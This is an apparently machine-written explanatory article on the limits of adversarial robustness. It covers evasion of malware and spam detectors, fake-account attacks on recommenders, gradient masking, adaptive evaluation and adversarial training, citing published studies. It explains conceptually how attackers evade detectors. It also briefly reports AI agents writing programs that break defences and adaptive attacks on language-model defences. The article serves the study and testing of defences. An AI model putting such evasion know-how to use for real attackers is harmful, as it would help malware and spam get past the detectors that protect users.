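# Limits of Adversarial Robustness in Detection and Recommendation Systems

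## Detectors, recommenders and attackers who respond

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Detectors and recommenders face such attacks every day. Detectors separate harmful objects from harmless ones, for example by filtering spam, quarantining malicious software (malware), stopping fraudulent payments or marking text as machine-written. Recommenders choose which few of thousands of products, films or posts a person will see first. Attackers can make money by defeating either kind of system, and they change their methods once the system hinders them.

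Most machine learning assumes that the source of the data does not react to the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that this assumption fails wherever an opponent supplies the data. Their examples included spam, computer intrusion, fraud and web search, where site owners alter pages and links to climb the rankings. In these fields, deploying a model itself changes the data. Ordinary methods for handling drift (any change over time in the data a deployed model receives) do not cover this, because they allow the data to change with time but not in response to the model.

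The two main defenses are adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst altered inputs a search can find, and certificates, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits can change a given output. Both require the defender to specify in advance what an attacker can do, but attackers may do things the defender didn't specify.

### From an object to a verdict

Before a model can assess a program or an e-mail, software must turn the object into a list of numbers, called its features. DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, checks each app for certain permissions, web addresses, text strings and components, and records 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes this step as x = φ(z), where z is the object, φ is the feature mapping and x is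 the resulting vector. The model then computes a score from x, and a detector flags the object if the score exceeds a threshold. DREBIN's score is linear, meaning that it is the sum of the weights of the features present. A feature's weight is positive if it points to malware and negative if it points to benign software.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises the false positive rate, the share of honest inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Dalvi and colleagues derived the best threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If correct decisions count as zero, and losing an honest e-mail is nine times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed nine to one. Their detector was naive Bayes, a standard spam filter of the time. It compares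 how often each word occurs in spam and in honest mail, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. It then adds up the weights, naively assuming that words occur independently, so it too compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

Suppose a linear detector flags any file that scores above 0, and a malicious file scores +3. The attacker cannot remove anything from the file without breaking it, but can add four harmless features with weights −1.5, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.3. To lower the score with the fewest additions, the attacker adds the features with the most negative weights first.

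| Harmless features in the file | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | caught |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | caught |
| −1.5, −1.0 | 0.5 | caught |
| −1.5, −1.0, −0.8 | −0.3 | missed |
| −1.5, −1.0, −0.8, −0.3 | −0.6 | missed |

The four features allow sixteen versions of the file, counting the original, and only the last two in the table get through. An oblivious attacker, who doesn't take the defence into account, might add three features at random and would succeed one time in four. An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it, succeeds every time.

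The defender could lower the threshold to −0.7, which would catch all sixteen versions, but every harmless file with a score between −0.7 and 0 would then set off an alarm. The fix also works only while the list of four features is complete. If the attacker adds a fifth harmless feature with a weight of −0.2, the file's score drops to −0.8 and it gets through again.

Dalvi and colleagues also assigned a cost to each change and a value to getting through. Their attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap to the threshold, and leaves the object alone if that set costs more than success is worth. If each addition in the example costs one unit, evasion costs three, so an author who gains only two units from getting the file through has no reason to change it. A defence can therefore work by making evasion cost more than it is worth, even if evasion remains possible.

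### The first attacks on learned filters

Spammers used these tactics before researchers had a theory of them. A year after proposing Bayesian spam filtering, Graham (2003) wrote in a progress report, *So Far, So Good*, that spammers could evade such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, and his own filter still caught over 99.7 percent of spam.

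A few months later John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, showed how a sender could do better. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter, which helped him find the additional words that worked. Atwood pointed out in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that the sender needs feedback about which messages arrive. One source of feedback was a tiny image that the reader's mail program fetched from the sender's server. Microsoft cut off this source when it made Outlook Express block such images in mail from strangers, which limited what attackers could learn about the filter's weights without changing the weights themselves.

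In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) tested another way to learn which words a filter treats as legitimate. He tried the uncommon words near his e-mail address on the web and found that about 40 percent were pure "ham", words typical of his legitimate mail. This method was less effective than the 10,000 messages but practical. He attributed the filter's weakness to the way Bayesian filters credit such words anywhere in a message.

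These attacks change the message but not the filter. If a filter learns from incoming mail, an attacker can also corrupt it by writing some of the mail it learns from. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) shared the abstract of a study in which controlling 1 percent of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. The researchers filled spam with whole dictionaries of words, so the filter learned to block legitimate mail. Mason said he had not seen spammers use attacks like this.

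*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an episode from 2005, when spammers began to put their text inside images, where filters that read words could not detect it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images. Defenders moved to models that learn from simple visual properties, and image spam declined, though spammers remained active.

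### How a recommender fills a list

A recommender has no harmful class to detect. It estimates how much each user would like each item, and collaborative filtering does this purely from what users have rated or clicked in the past, with no description of the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the approach that did best in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Every user gets a vector p of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and every item a vector q of the same length. One position may turn out to measure how serious a film is and how much the user cares for seriousness, though nobody fixes these meanings beforehand. The predicted rating is

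μ + b(item) + b(user) + q·p

where μ is the average of all ratings, the two b terms record how far this item and this user tend to lie above or below it, and q·p multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. In their example the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above it, and Joe is a critical user who rates 0.3 below it, which gives 3.9 before taste comes in. If Joe's vector were (1, 0.5) and the film's (0.8, −0.2), taste would add 0.7 and the prediction would be 4.6.

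The system learns these numbers by going through the ratings one at a time. For each rating, it computes the error e, the actual rating minus the predicted one, then adds γ(e·p − λq) to q and updates p in the same way. γ sets the step size, and λ keeps the numbers small so that the model does not simply memorise the ratings. To build a top-N list, the recommender predicts a rating for every item the user has not rated and shows the N items with the highest predictions.

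An attacker can exploit that update rule. When a user rates an item higher than the system predicted, the item's vector moves towards that user's vector. An attacker can therefore create accounts whose ratings resemble those of many real users, then have them give one product five stars, which moves the product's vector towards the vectors of all those users. This is called a fake-user attack, or shilling.

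Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested fake accounts against an older kind of recommender, which predicts from the ratings of the twenty most similar users. Earlier experiments by O'Mahony and colleagues had looked at predicted ratings, and Lam and Riedl built on them by measuring changes in the list of recommended films. Their data were about a million ratings by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 100 fake accounts, which rated ordinary films close to their public averages and gave the top mark to 22 target films. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to roughly eleven. They chose 40 because half of all searches on the site went no deeper. A related algorithm that compares items instead of users was much less affected, and even the strongest attack left the average list with less than one target film.

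The operators would have had trouble noticing the attack that filled the lists. Average prediction error, the usual check on a recommender's quality, rose by only 0.019 stars during it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A spammer may only want one message delivered, while another attacker may want to make the whole service unusable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for recommenders in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, where sellers promote or demote particular items and competitors of the platform may try to spoil all its recommendations.

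Attackers also differ in when they can act. Evasion means changing an input at the moment of decision so that a trained model misjudges it. Poisoning means planting data in the training set so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Adding good words to spam is evasion, and shilling is poisoning. The official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes both. In evasion, the attacker's options form a perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of an input that the threat model lets the attacker produce. The malicious file with four optional additions has a perturbation set of sixteen versions.

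An attacker with white-box access knows the features, the model and its weights. Score-based access lets the attacker submit inputs and see their scores, while label-only access shows only the verdicts. In the small example, an attacker who sees scores can learn all four weights by adding each harmless feature to the file in turn. If the attacker sees only verdicts, all four tests return "flagged", and the attacker has to start trying combinations. Biggio and Roli also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks it, and tries the result on the real target. They doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all. The attacker must at least find out what sort of features the detector uses, since adding code that never runs, for example, has no effect on a detector that watches a program's behaviour.

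It is doubtful that anyone outside a laboratory attacks a model using knowledge of its internals. White-box research relies mainly on *gradients*, the rates at which the model's score changes with each feature. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that real attackers cannot read the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used them. Blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it, are the more practical threat against such detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) likewise considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a successful evasion raises no alert for anyone to study.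 Another reason to test against well-informed attackers is the older principle, cited by Pierazzi and colleagues for their own experiments, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

### Small changes to pixels, large changes to programs

Much of the mathematics of robustness comes from work on images. In 2013 and 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that altering the pixels of a correctly classified photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, could change the label a neural network gave it. Biggio and Roli cite spam research from ten years earlier to show that the field is older than this discovery, though many later papers date the field from it because it drew so much attention.

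In a standard threat model for these images, the attacker receives a correctly classified image x and may add a perturbation δ whose size stays below a small limit ε. Size may mean the largest change to any one pixel, the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, or the number of pixels that differ. The allowed images then form a simple region around x that is convenient to search and to prove results about.

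Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because their viewers do not mind. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Malware has to keep working, but its author still has what Gilmer and colleagues call a "vast action space" of possible changes to the code. The usual measures of distance also do not reliably match what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it counts as a large change on any of these measures.

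An image also has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range, whereas a program has no fixed length and its author can keep adding harmless code. In a recommender the attacker's unit is the account, and a single new account can rate every film on the site, as Lam and Riedl's did. The expense of opening accounts and the risk that somebody notices them hold such an attacker back, but a limit on the size of δ accounts for neither.

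Researchers therefore separate feature space, the numbers a model computes, from problem space, the real programs, messages and accounts. An attack in feature space is just arithmetic on the feature vector x. But nobody can run a feature vector, as *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) observes, so the attacker needs an actual program with the desired features. Converting features back into an input is easy for images, whose features are the pixels, but hard for software, because the mapping φ from programs to features usually has no inverse. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) adds that φ usually has no gradient to follow either.

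According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered program must still do what it did before, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing such as the removal of dead code. Meeting these requirements tends to add features the attacker did not choose, which can help the defender. Suppose that in the toy example the harmless component with weight −0.8 works only together with a library whose weight is +0.7. The pair lowers the score by only 0.1, so all four additions now leave the file at 0.1, and the detector catches it. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that evasion in problem space is possible only if evasion is possible in feature space under the matching constraints. A feature-space guarantee therefore carries over to real objects, as long as their features stay within the limits it assumes.

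Their experiment shows how easily real objects can exceed those limits. They took malware that a detector had correctly flagged, from a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, and inserted code from benign apps in such a way that it would never run. The targets were DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Every app that their tool managed to build evaded its target. This success rate is a worst case for the defender, because the attackers had full knowledge of both detectors and apps on which the tool crashed were not counted. Still, most insertions took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM did make the attackers change more features, but a single piece of transplanted code can supply several at once, and Sec-SVM was barely harder to evade than DREBIN.

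## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attack's success rate depends on how good the attack is and how strong the defence is. If only 5 percent of attempts get through, the defence may be strong, or the tester may have searched badly for attacks that work. For example, a test that let attackers change only one feature at a time could have made Sec-SVM look much safer than it is.

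Random testing cannot show that a defence will withstand an attacker who knows it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately and needs to find only one. The defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works.

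In the small example with four optional features, a tester can try all sixteen versions of the file. A detector with 10,000 features, each present or absent, has up to 2^10,000 possible inputs. The tester can search only a tiny part of them, so the attack's measured success rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

### Two models to satisfy at once

A common defence adds a second model that scores each input for signs of tampering. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, built an Android malware detector called PAD-SMA this way. Its first model, f, classifies an app as benign or malicious, and its second, g, gives the app a suspicion score. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the system keeps f's classification. If the score exceeds τ but f classifies the app as benign, the system can either set the app aside for further analysis or treat it as malicious. Jafari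 and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, call these the deferred and conservative modes.

An oblivious attacker looks for an altered app x′ that satisfies one condition, and an adaptive attacker for one that satisfies two:

- oblivious: f(x′) = benign
- adaptive: f(x′) = benign and g(x′) ≤ τ

The malicious file in the earlier example scores +3 against a threshold of 0, and the attacker can add harmless features weighted −1.5, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.3, plus a new one weighted −0.4. The defender now adds a second model that flags any file containing both the −1.5 and −0.8 features, because benign files rarely contain both. An oblivious attacker adds the three strongest features and lowers the score to −0.3, but the second model flags the file. A test that used only this attacker would report an attack success rate of zero. An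 adaptive attacker leaves out the −0.8 feature, adds the other four for a score of −0.2, and evades both models. The second model has only increased the number of changes needed from three to four.

With thousands of features, attackers usually combine the two conditions into one quantity and try to make it small:

L(x′) + λ·g(x′)

Here L measures how far f is from calling the app benign, and λ sets how much weight the second model, g, gets. If λ is too small, the search ends on apps that g flags, and if λ is too large, it ends on apps that f flags. A tester who tries only one poor value of λ can therefore fail to evade a weak pair of models and mistake the failure for robustness.

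Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. This seems slightly too harsh for a defence that is about to go into service. Much of the malware already in circulation was not designed to evade the new defence, and a test against unaware attackers estimates how well the defence will work against that malware. The estimate stops being useful once attackers start to respond.

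### When a defence hides the way past it

Most attacks with white-box access use the gradient to find the direction that lowers the model's score most, take a small step that way, and repeat. A defence can stop this procedure by making the gradient useless, without removing any evasive inputs. This is called gradient masking. For example, the score might fall in steps, like a staircase, as the attacker changes a feature. The slope is zero on each step, so the attacker can't use the gradient to find a lower step, even if one is close by.

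*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking in image classifiers. Some defences use rounding or similar operations that have no usable gradient. Others alter each input at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. A few pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient in each case. For the randomised defences, they averaged over many random draws.

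Athalye and colleagues tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported that the model still classified 80 percent of attacked images correctly. The encoding changes in steps, so Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30 percent. A model with adversarial training and no encoding classified 47 percent correctly. The encoding made the model less robust because the designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

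The designers' own results indicated that the direct attack was weak. Even with full access to the defended model, it cut accuracy only to 80 percent, while images crafted against a different model cut accuracy to 67 percent. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the direct attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of masking:

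- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds evasive inputs that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the changes, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

Carlini and colleagues add a check that doubling the number of search steps does not raise the attack's success rate. A test can pass all of these checks and still be too weak, but failing one is good evidence that something is wrong with the attack.

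### Two rounds of broken defences

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that Athalye and colleagues tested. All nine came without proofs, and their designers claimed that they resisted attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on image changes that each defence's designers had set. One defence randomly resized and padded images, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

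The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training, but they were still far from secure. Under attack, one classified 47 percent of images correctly, and the other classified about 15 percent correctly even though the attacker was limited to smaller changes.

By 2020 the designers of almost all new defences were running adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. They aimed only to show that each defence was weaker than its designers had reported, so they did not always drive accuracy to zero, but for most of the defences they reduced it to that of an undefended model.

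Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several had also optimised a quantity that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an input the model classified correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues shared their results, every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

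No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a conclusion that now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a description of a defence and its code, and asked them to write a program that defeats it. Their best combination of agents broke 87 percent of the defences written as teaching exercises and 37 percent of those taken from researchers' own code. In a version of the benchmark released earlier that year, Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported that the best single agent broke 21 percent of the defences from researchers' code. AI models have improved a great deal since these tests, so agents can probably now break well over 37 percent. Defenders can use the same agents to test a defence before they release it.

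Defences for language models have fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most failed, although the designers of most had reported almost no successful attacks.

### PAD-SMA, tested twice

PAD-SMA had stronger evidence to support it than most malware defences. Li and colleagues trained both of its models on altered malware and tested it with attacks designed to account for the second model. On Malscan, a public collection of Android apps, it kept at least 83.45 percent accuracy on malware under 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes.

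Li and colleagues also tested mimicry, an attack that uses no gradients and only needs to query the two models. It copies features from benign apps, trying up to 30 of them as templates. Mimicry succeeded about 46 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for a standard gradient attack with full access to both models. They reported mimicry as an exception to PAD-SMA's robustness, but by the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, its success was also a reason to doubt the gradient attacks.

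Li and colleagues had a theoretical reason to think that longer searches would not help. They designed the second model to give the attacker's combined objective a single peak, which a search can climb without getting stuck. They then proved that after T steps their own attack has at most a fraction

exp(−r·T/d)

of its initial gap to the best attack left to close. Here d is the number of features, and r depends on how sharply the two models curve and is always less than 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, however, this fraction is at least 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at most 1 percent of the progress towards the best attack. Even at 10,000 steps it would guarantee no more than 63 percent. The proof also requires a curvature condition that, by their own measurements, did not hold everywhere on Malscan.

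Jafari and Shameli-Sendi repeated the test with stronger attacks. They used the same collection of 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018 and described each app by the presence or absence of 10,000 features. They attacked all 3,104 malicious apps in their test set with full knowledge of the detectors, and ran each gradient search for 10,000 steps. Li and colleagues had mostly used 100 to 500 steps.

They also fixed a problem with rounding. An app either has a feature or does not, but a gradient search changes features by fractions and may end with a value like 0.3. Earlier tests rounded such values at 0.5 or at random, which often undid the evasion. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi rounded features one at a time, starting with those the search had changed most, and stopped as soon as the app evaded detection. For one well-known attack on PAD-SMA, better rounding alone raised the success rate from 8.25 to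 36.82 percent. The gradient attack that had succeeded about 4 percent of the time in the original test reached 79.90 percent with the longer search, tuned settings and new rounding.

Their own attack, designed for features that are either present or absent, did better. It evaded PAD-SMA 36.34 percent of the time when it could change at most ten features, and 94.56 percent of the time with no limit.

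They ran the same attack on seven other detectors. Four of these add a second model to an ordinary neural network. KDE and DLA check for unusual activity inside the network, DNN+ adds an extra output class for altered apps, and ICNN examines the features directly. The other three are the plain network and two adversarially trained versions of it, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA. The table gives percentages, with every suspicious app counted as malicious.

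| Detector | Defence | Honest apps flagged | Success, attacker ignores second model | Success, up to 10 changes | Success, up to 50 changes | Success, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | none | 3.13 | – | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| KDE | second model | 5.53 | 91.75 | 93.07 | 100 | 100 |
| DLA | second model | 4.28 | 94.17 | 91.20 | 100 | 100 |
| DNN+ | second model | 6.22 | 61.37 | 97.45 | 100 | 100 |
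| ICNN | second model | 10.63 | 97.91 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| AT-rFGSM | adversarial training | 6.45 | – | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | adversarial training | 9.61 | – | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |
| PAD-SMA | both | 10.43 | 3.32 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |

Adding a second model without adversarial training gave almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. The median successful attack on each of those four detectors changed four features, the same as for the plain network. ICNN more than tripled the share of benign apps flagged without changing the attack's success rate at ten changes. Adversarial training helped, at least against attackers who could make only a few changes. The median successful attack changed 30 features on AT-MaxMA and 13 on PAD-SMA.

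PAD-SMA shows the largest gap between the two kinds of test. An oblivious attacker, who ignored its second model, succeeded 3.32 percent of the time, and one who took that model into account succeeded 94.56 percent of the time. The oblivious attacker's success rate also depends on what the operator does with suspicious apps. In deferred mode, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi leave these apps out of the calculation, and the rate rises to 100 percent, because the second model had set aside 96.68 percent of the altered apps and all the rest got through.

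### From feature vectors back to programs

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked feature vectors without building the corresponding apps. They showed that PAD-SMA's models misjudge many feature vectors within the study's assumed limits, but not that a malware author could turn 94.56 percent of malicious apps into working programs that evade PAD-SMA.

Li and colleagues built real modified apps, using mimicry and two of the gradient-based attacks from their tests, and checked whether random samples of 100 still worked. They ran each app on an emulator with a tool that generates random user activity, and compared its behaviour before and after the changes. In the sample from DREBIN, an older collection, 80 apps passed this check unmodified and 65 to 68 passed after an attack. In the second sample, 76 passed unmodified and 58 to 65 after an attack. The changes therefore broke roughly one working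 app in five. Some failed because Android would not run the inserted code, others because the app detected a changed function name and stopped with an error.

More recent tests on real programs account for altered apps that no longer work. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports each raw success rate alongside an adjusted rate, the raw rate multiplied by the average share of altered apps that still work. If 90 percent of apps evade the detector and 70 percent still work, the adjusted rate is 63 percent. This assumes that apps that evade the detector break as often as the rest, but they may break more often if evasion requires heavier changes. *PhantomCall* (2026) avoids this assumption by measuring the share of evading apps that keep their original behaviour.

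Defenders cannot depend on an attacker's changes breaking the app, because attackers can learn to make fewer changes. *DroidBreaker* needed 10 to 30 times fewer modifications than an earlier attack that inserted whole blocks of benign code, often with logic that did not fit the app.

### What a sound test reports

A sound evaluation report first states what the attacker knows. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each decision meet both conditions, but a fixed hidden value added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

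The report should also state the attacker's budget, meaning which changes the attacker can make and how many. Whether computing time belongs in that budget is disputed. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Carlini and colleagues see few realistic attackers who could run 100 search steps but not 1,000. *PhantomCall* measures how many evasive programs an attack produces in a given time, on the grounds that an attack that takes hours poses a different risk from one that takes minutes. Each position suits a different purpose. A tester who stops the search early will overrate the defence, while a malware author who needs thousands of variants cares how long each one takes.

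A limit on the attacker's queries is firmer, because the detector's operator can count queries and cut them off. Attacks without access to the model's internals may need more than 100,000 queries, so a low success rate after a few hundred is weak evidence that the detector would withstand a patient attacker. *DroidBreaker* reports its success rates at several query budgets.

Success rates should also be reported with false positive rates, since a detector can resist almost any attack by flagging nearly everything. The eight detectors in the table flag between 3 and 11 percent of benign apps, so adversarial training may appear to help partly because it makes detectors stricter in general. However, ICNN flags the most benign apps and shows no benefit, which suggests that strictness cannot be the whole explanation.

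A detector can have a lower attack success rate and still be worse, because the rate counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack gets 45 of those through, a success rate of 50 percent. Detector B catches only the 50 most obvious files, and the same attack gets 15 of those through, a rate of 30 percent. Under attack, A still stops 45 files, while B stops only 35. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) addresses this by fixing the false positive rate and attacking only files that every detector in the comparison catches at that setting.

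When a tester runs several attacks, the relevant measure is the share of inputs on which at least one succeeds. If two attacks each evade the detector on a different half of the malware samples, each has a success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who can try both can evade it with every sample.

Finally, a sound test measures the attack's success rate at many budgets, because a single budget can be misleading. With up to 50 changes, AT-MaxMA lets through 65 percent of attacks and PAD-SMA 90 percent. With no limit, PAD-SMA is the better defence by two points. For images, the success rate should reach 100 percent when there is no limit on changes, and a lower figure suggests that the attack is faulty. A lower figure is harder to interpret for malware, because its author has to keep the features that the program needs to work. The 5 percent of apps that PAD-SMA still caught may be impossible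 to disguise with permitted changes, or a better attack may get them through.

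## Adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training was the only defence in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests that made evasion noticeably harder. The defender attacks the model during training and corrects the mistakes the attacks expose, so the protection depends on which attacks the defender runs and how thorough they are.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss on the training data small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. With this choice, a detector's loss on a malicious file is 0.11 if it gives the file a 90 percent chance of being malicious, and 2.3 if it gives a 10 percent chance.

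Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this calculation. Their objective for image classifiers, which malware researchers have since adopted, is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is its perturbation set. The attacker solves the maximization by finding the allowed version of x on which the model does worst, and the defender solves the minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

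Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a malicious file and 2.3 on the worst altered version, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.7. A is better under the ordinary training objective, but B is better under the min-max objective, which counts only the worst loss. If the worst loss is low enough for every example, no allowed change to those examples can fool the model. This conclusion holds only for the true maximum loss, which a search may miss.

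A training round starts with a batch of examples. For each malicious one, the defender searches Δ(x) for the version with the highest loss under the current model, labels it as malicious, and adds it to the batch or substitutes it for the original. The defender usually leaves benign files unchanged, because their authors have no reason to disguise them, and then adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on this batch. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so the next round needs a new search.

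Each adjustment of θ can change which altered version is worst, so this procedure might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that does lower it. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds the worst input only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

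The results of adversarial training depend on whether the search for altered samples is repeated and whether those samples are labeled correctly. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes an early attempt without repetition, in which researchers crafted 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples and trained their networks on them for one more pass. Some networks became harder to evade, but adding more samples reversed the gain, and as much as 79 percent of the altered malware got through. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), adding altered Windows malware to the training data lowered evasion on both datasets tested, provided the samples had the correct label.

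### Projected gradient descent

For images, the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original image and repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

The sign of the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel's brightness by α in that direction, and the projection Π then resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. If a pixel's original brightness is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2, its brightness may range from 92 to 108. If the random start sets it to 105 and brightening it keeps raising the loss, the first step raises it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

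Mądry and colleagues used these settings, with seven steps per attack, to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for a similar network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent against an attack that takes a single large step, 50.0 percent against the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8 percent against a 20-step attack.

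Training with a one-step attack would have taken much less computation, but when ε was large, networks learned to recognise the narrow range of altered images the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD sometimes failed on small networks, which put every image in the same class even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The final losses were all similar, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence covers only attacks within the chosen ε, and a model can fail abruptly outside it. Their classifier for handwritten digits, trained with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, kept more than 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attack at that setting, but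 its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

### Changes that a program can survive

A defender can run PGD on a malware detector's feature vectors, but many of the results won't correspond to any working program. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, measured how much this matters. Their target was a neural network from a well-known commercial antivirus product. The network reads a report of what a program did while running on an isolated test machine, including the files it opened, the system settings it changed and the commands it ran.

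The researchers worked out how an attacker could change such a report by modifying the program. The attacker can add entries of any kind, since a program can always do something extra, and can replace most existing entries, for example by choosing another file name. Removing an entry, however, risks breaking the program. An agent then learned by trial and error which of these changes led to evasion. This method, called reinforcement learning, rewards software for success so that it gradually favours the actions that earn rewards. After each of the 15 rounds of attacks, the defenders retrained the detector on the reports that had evaded it.

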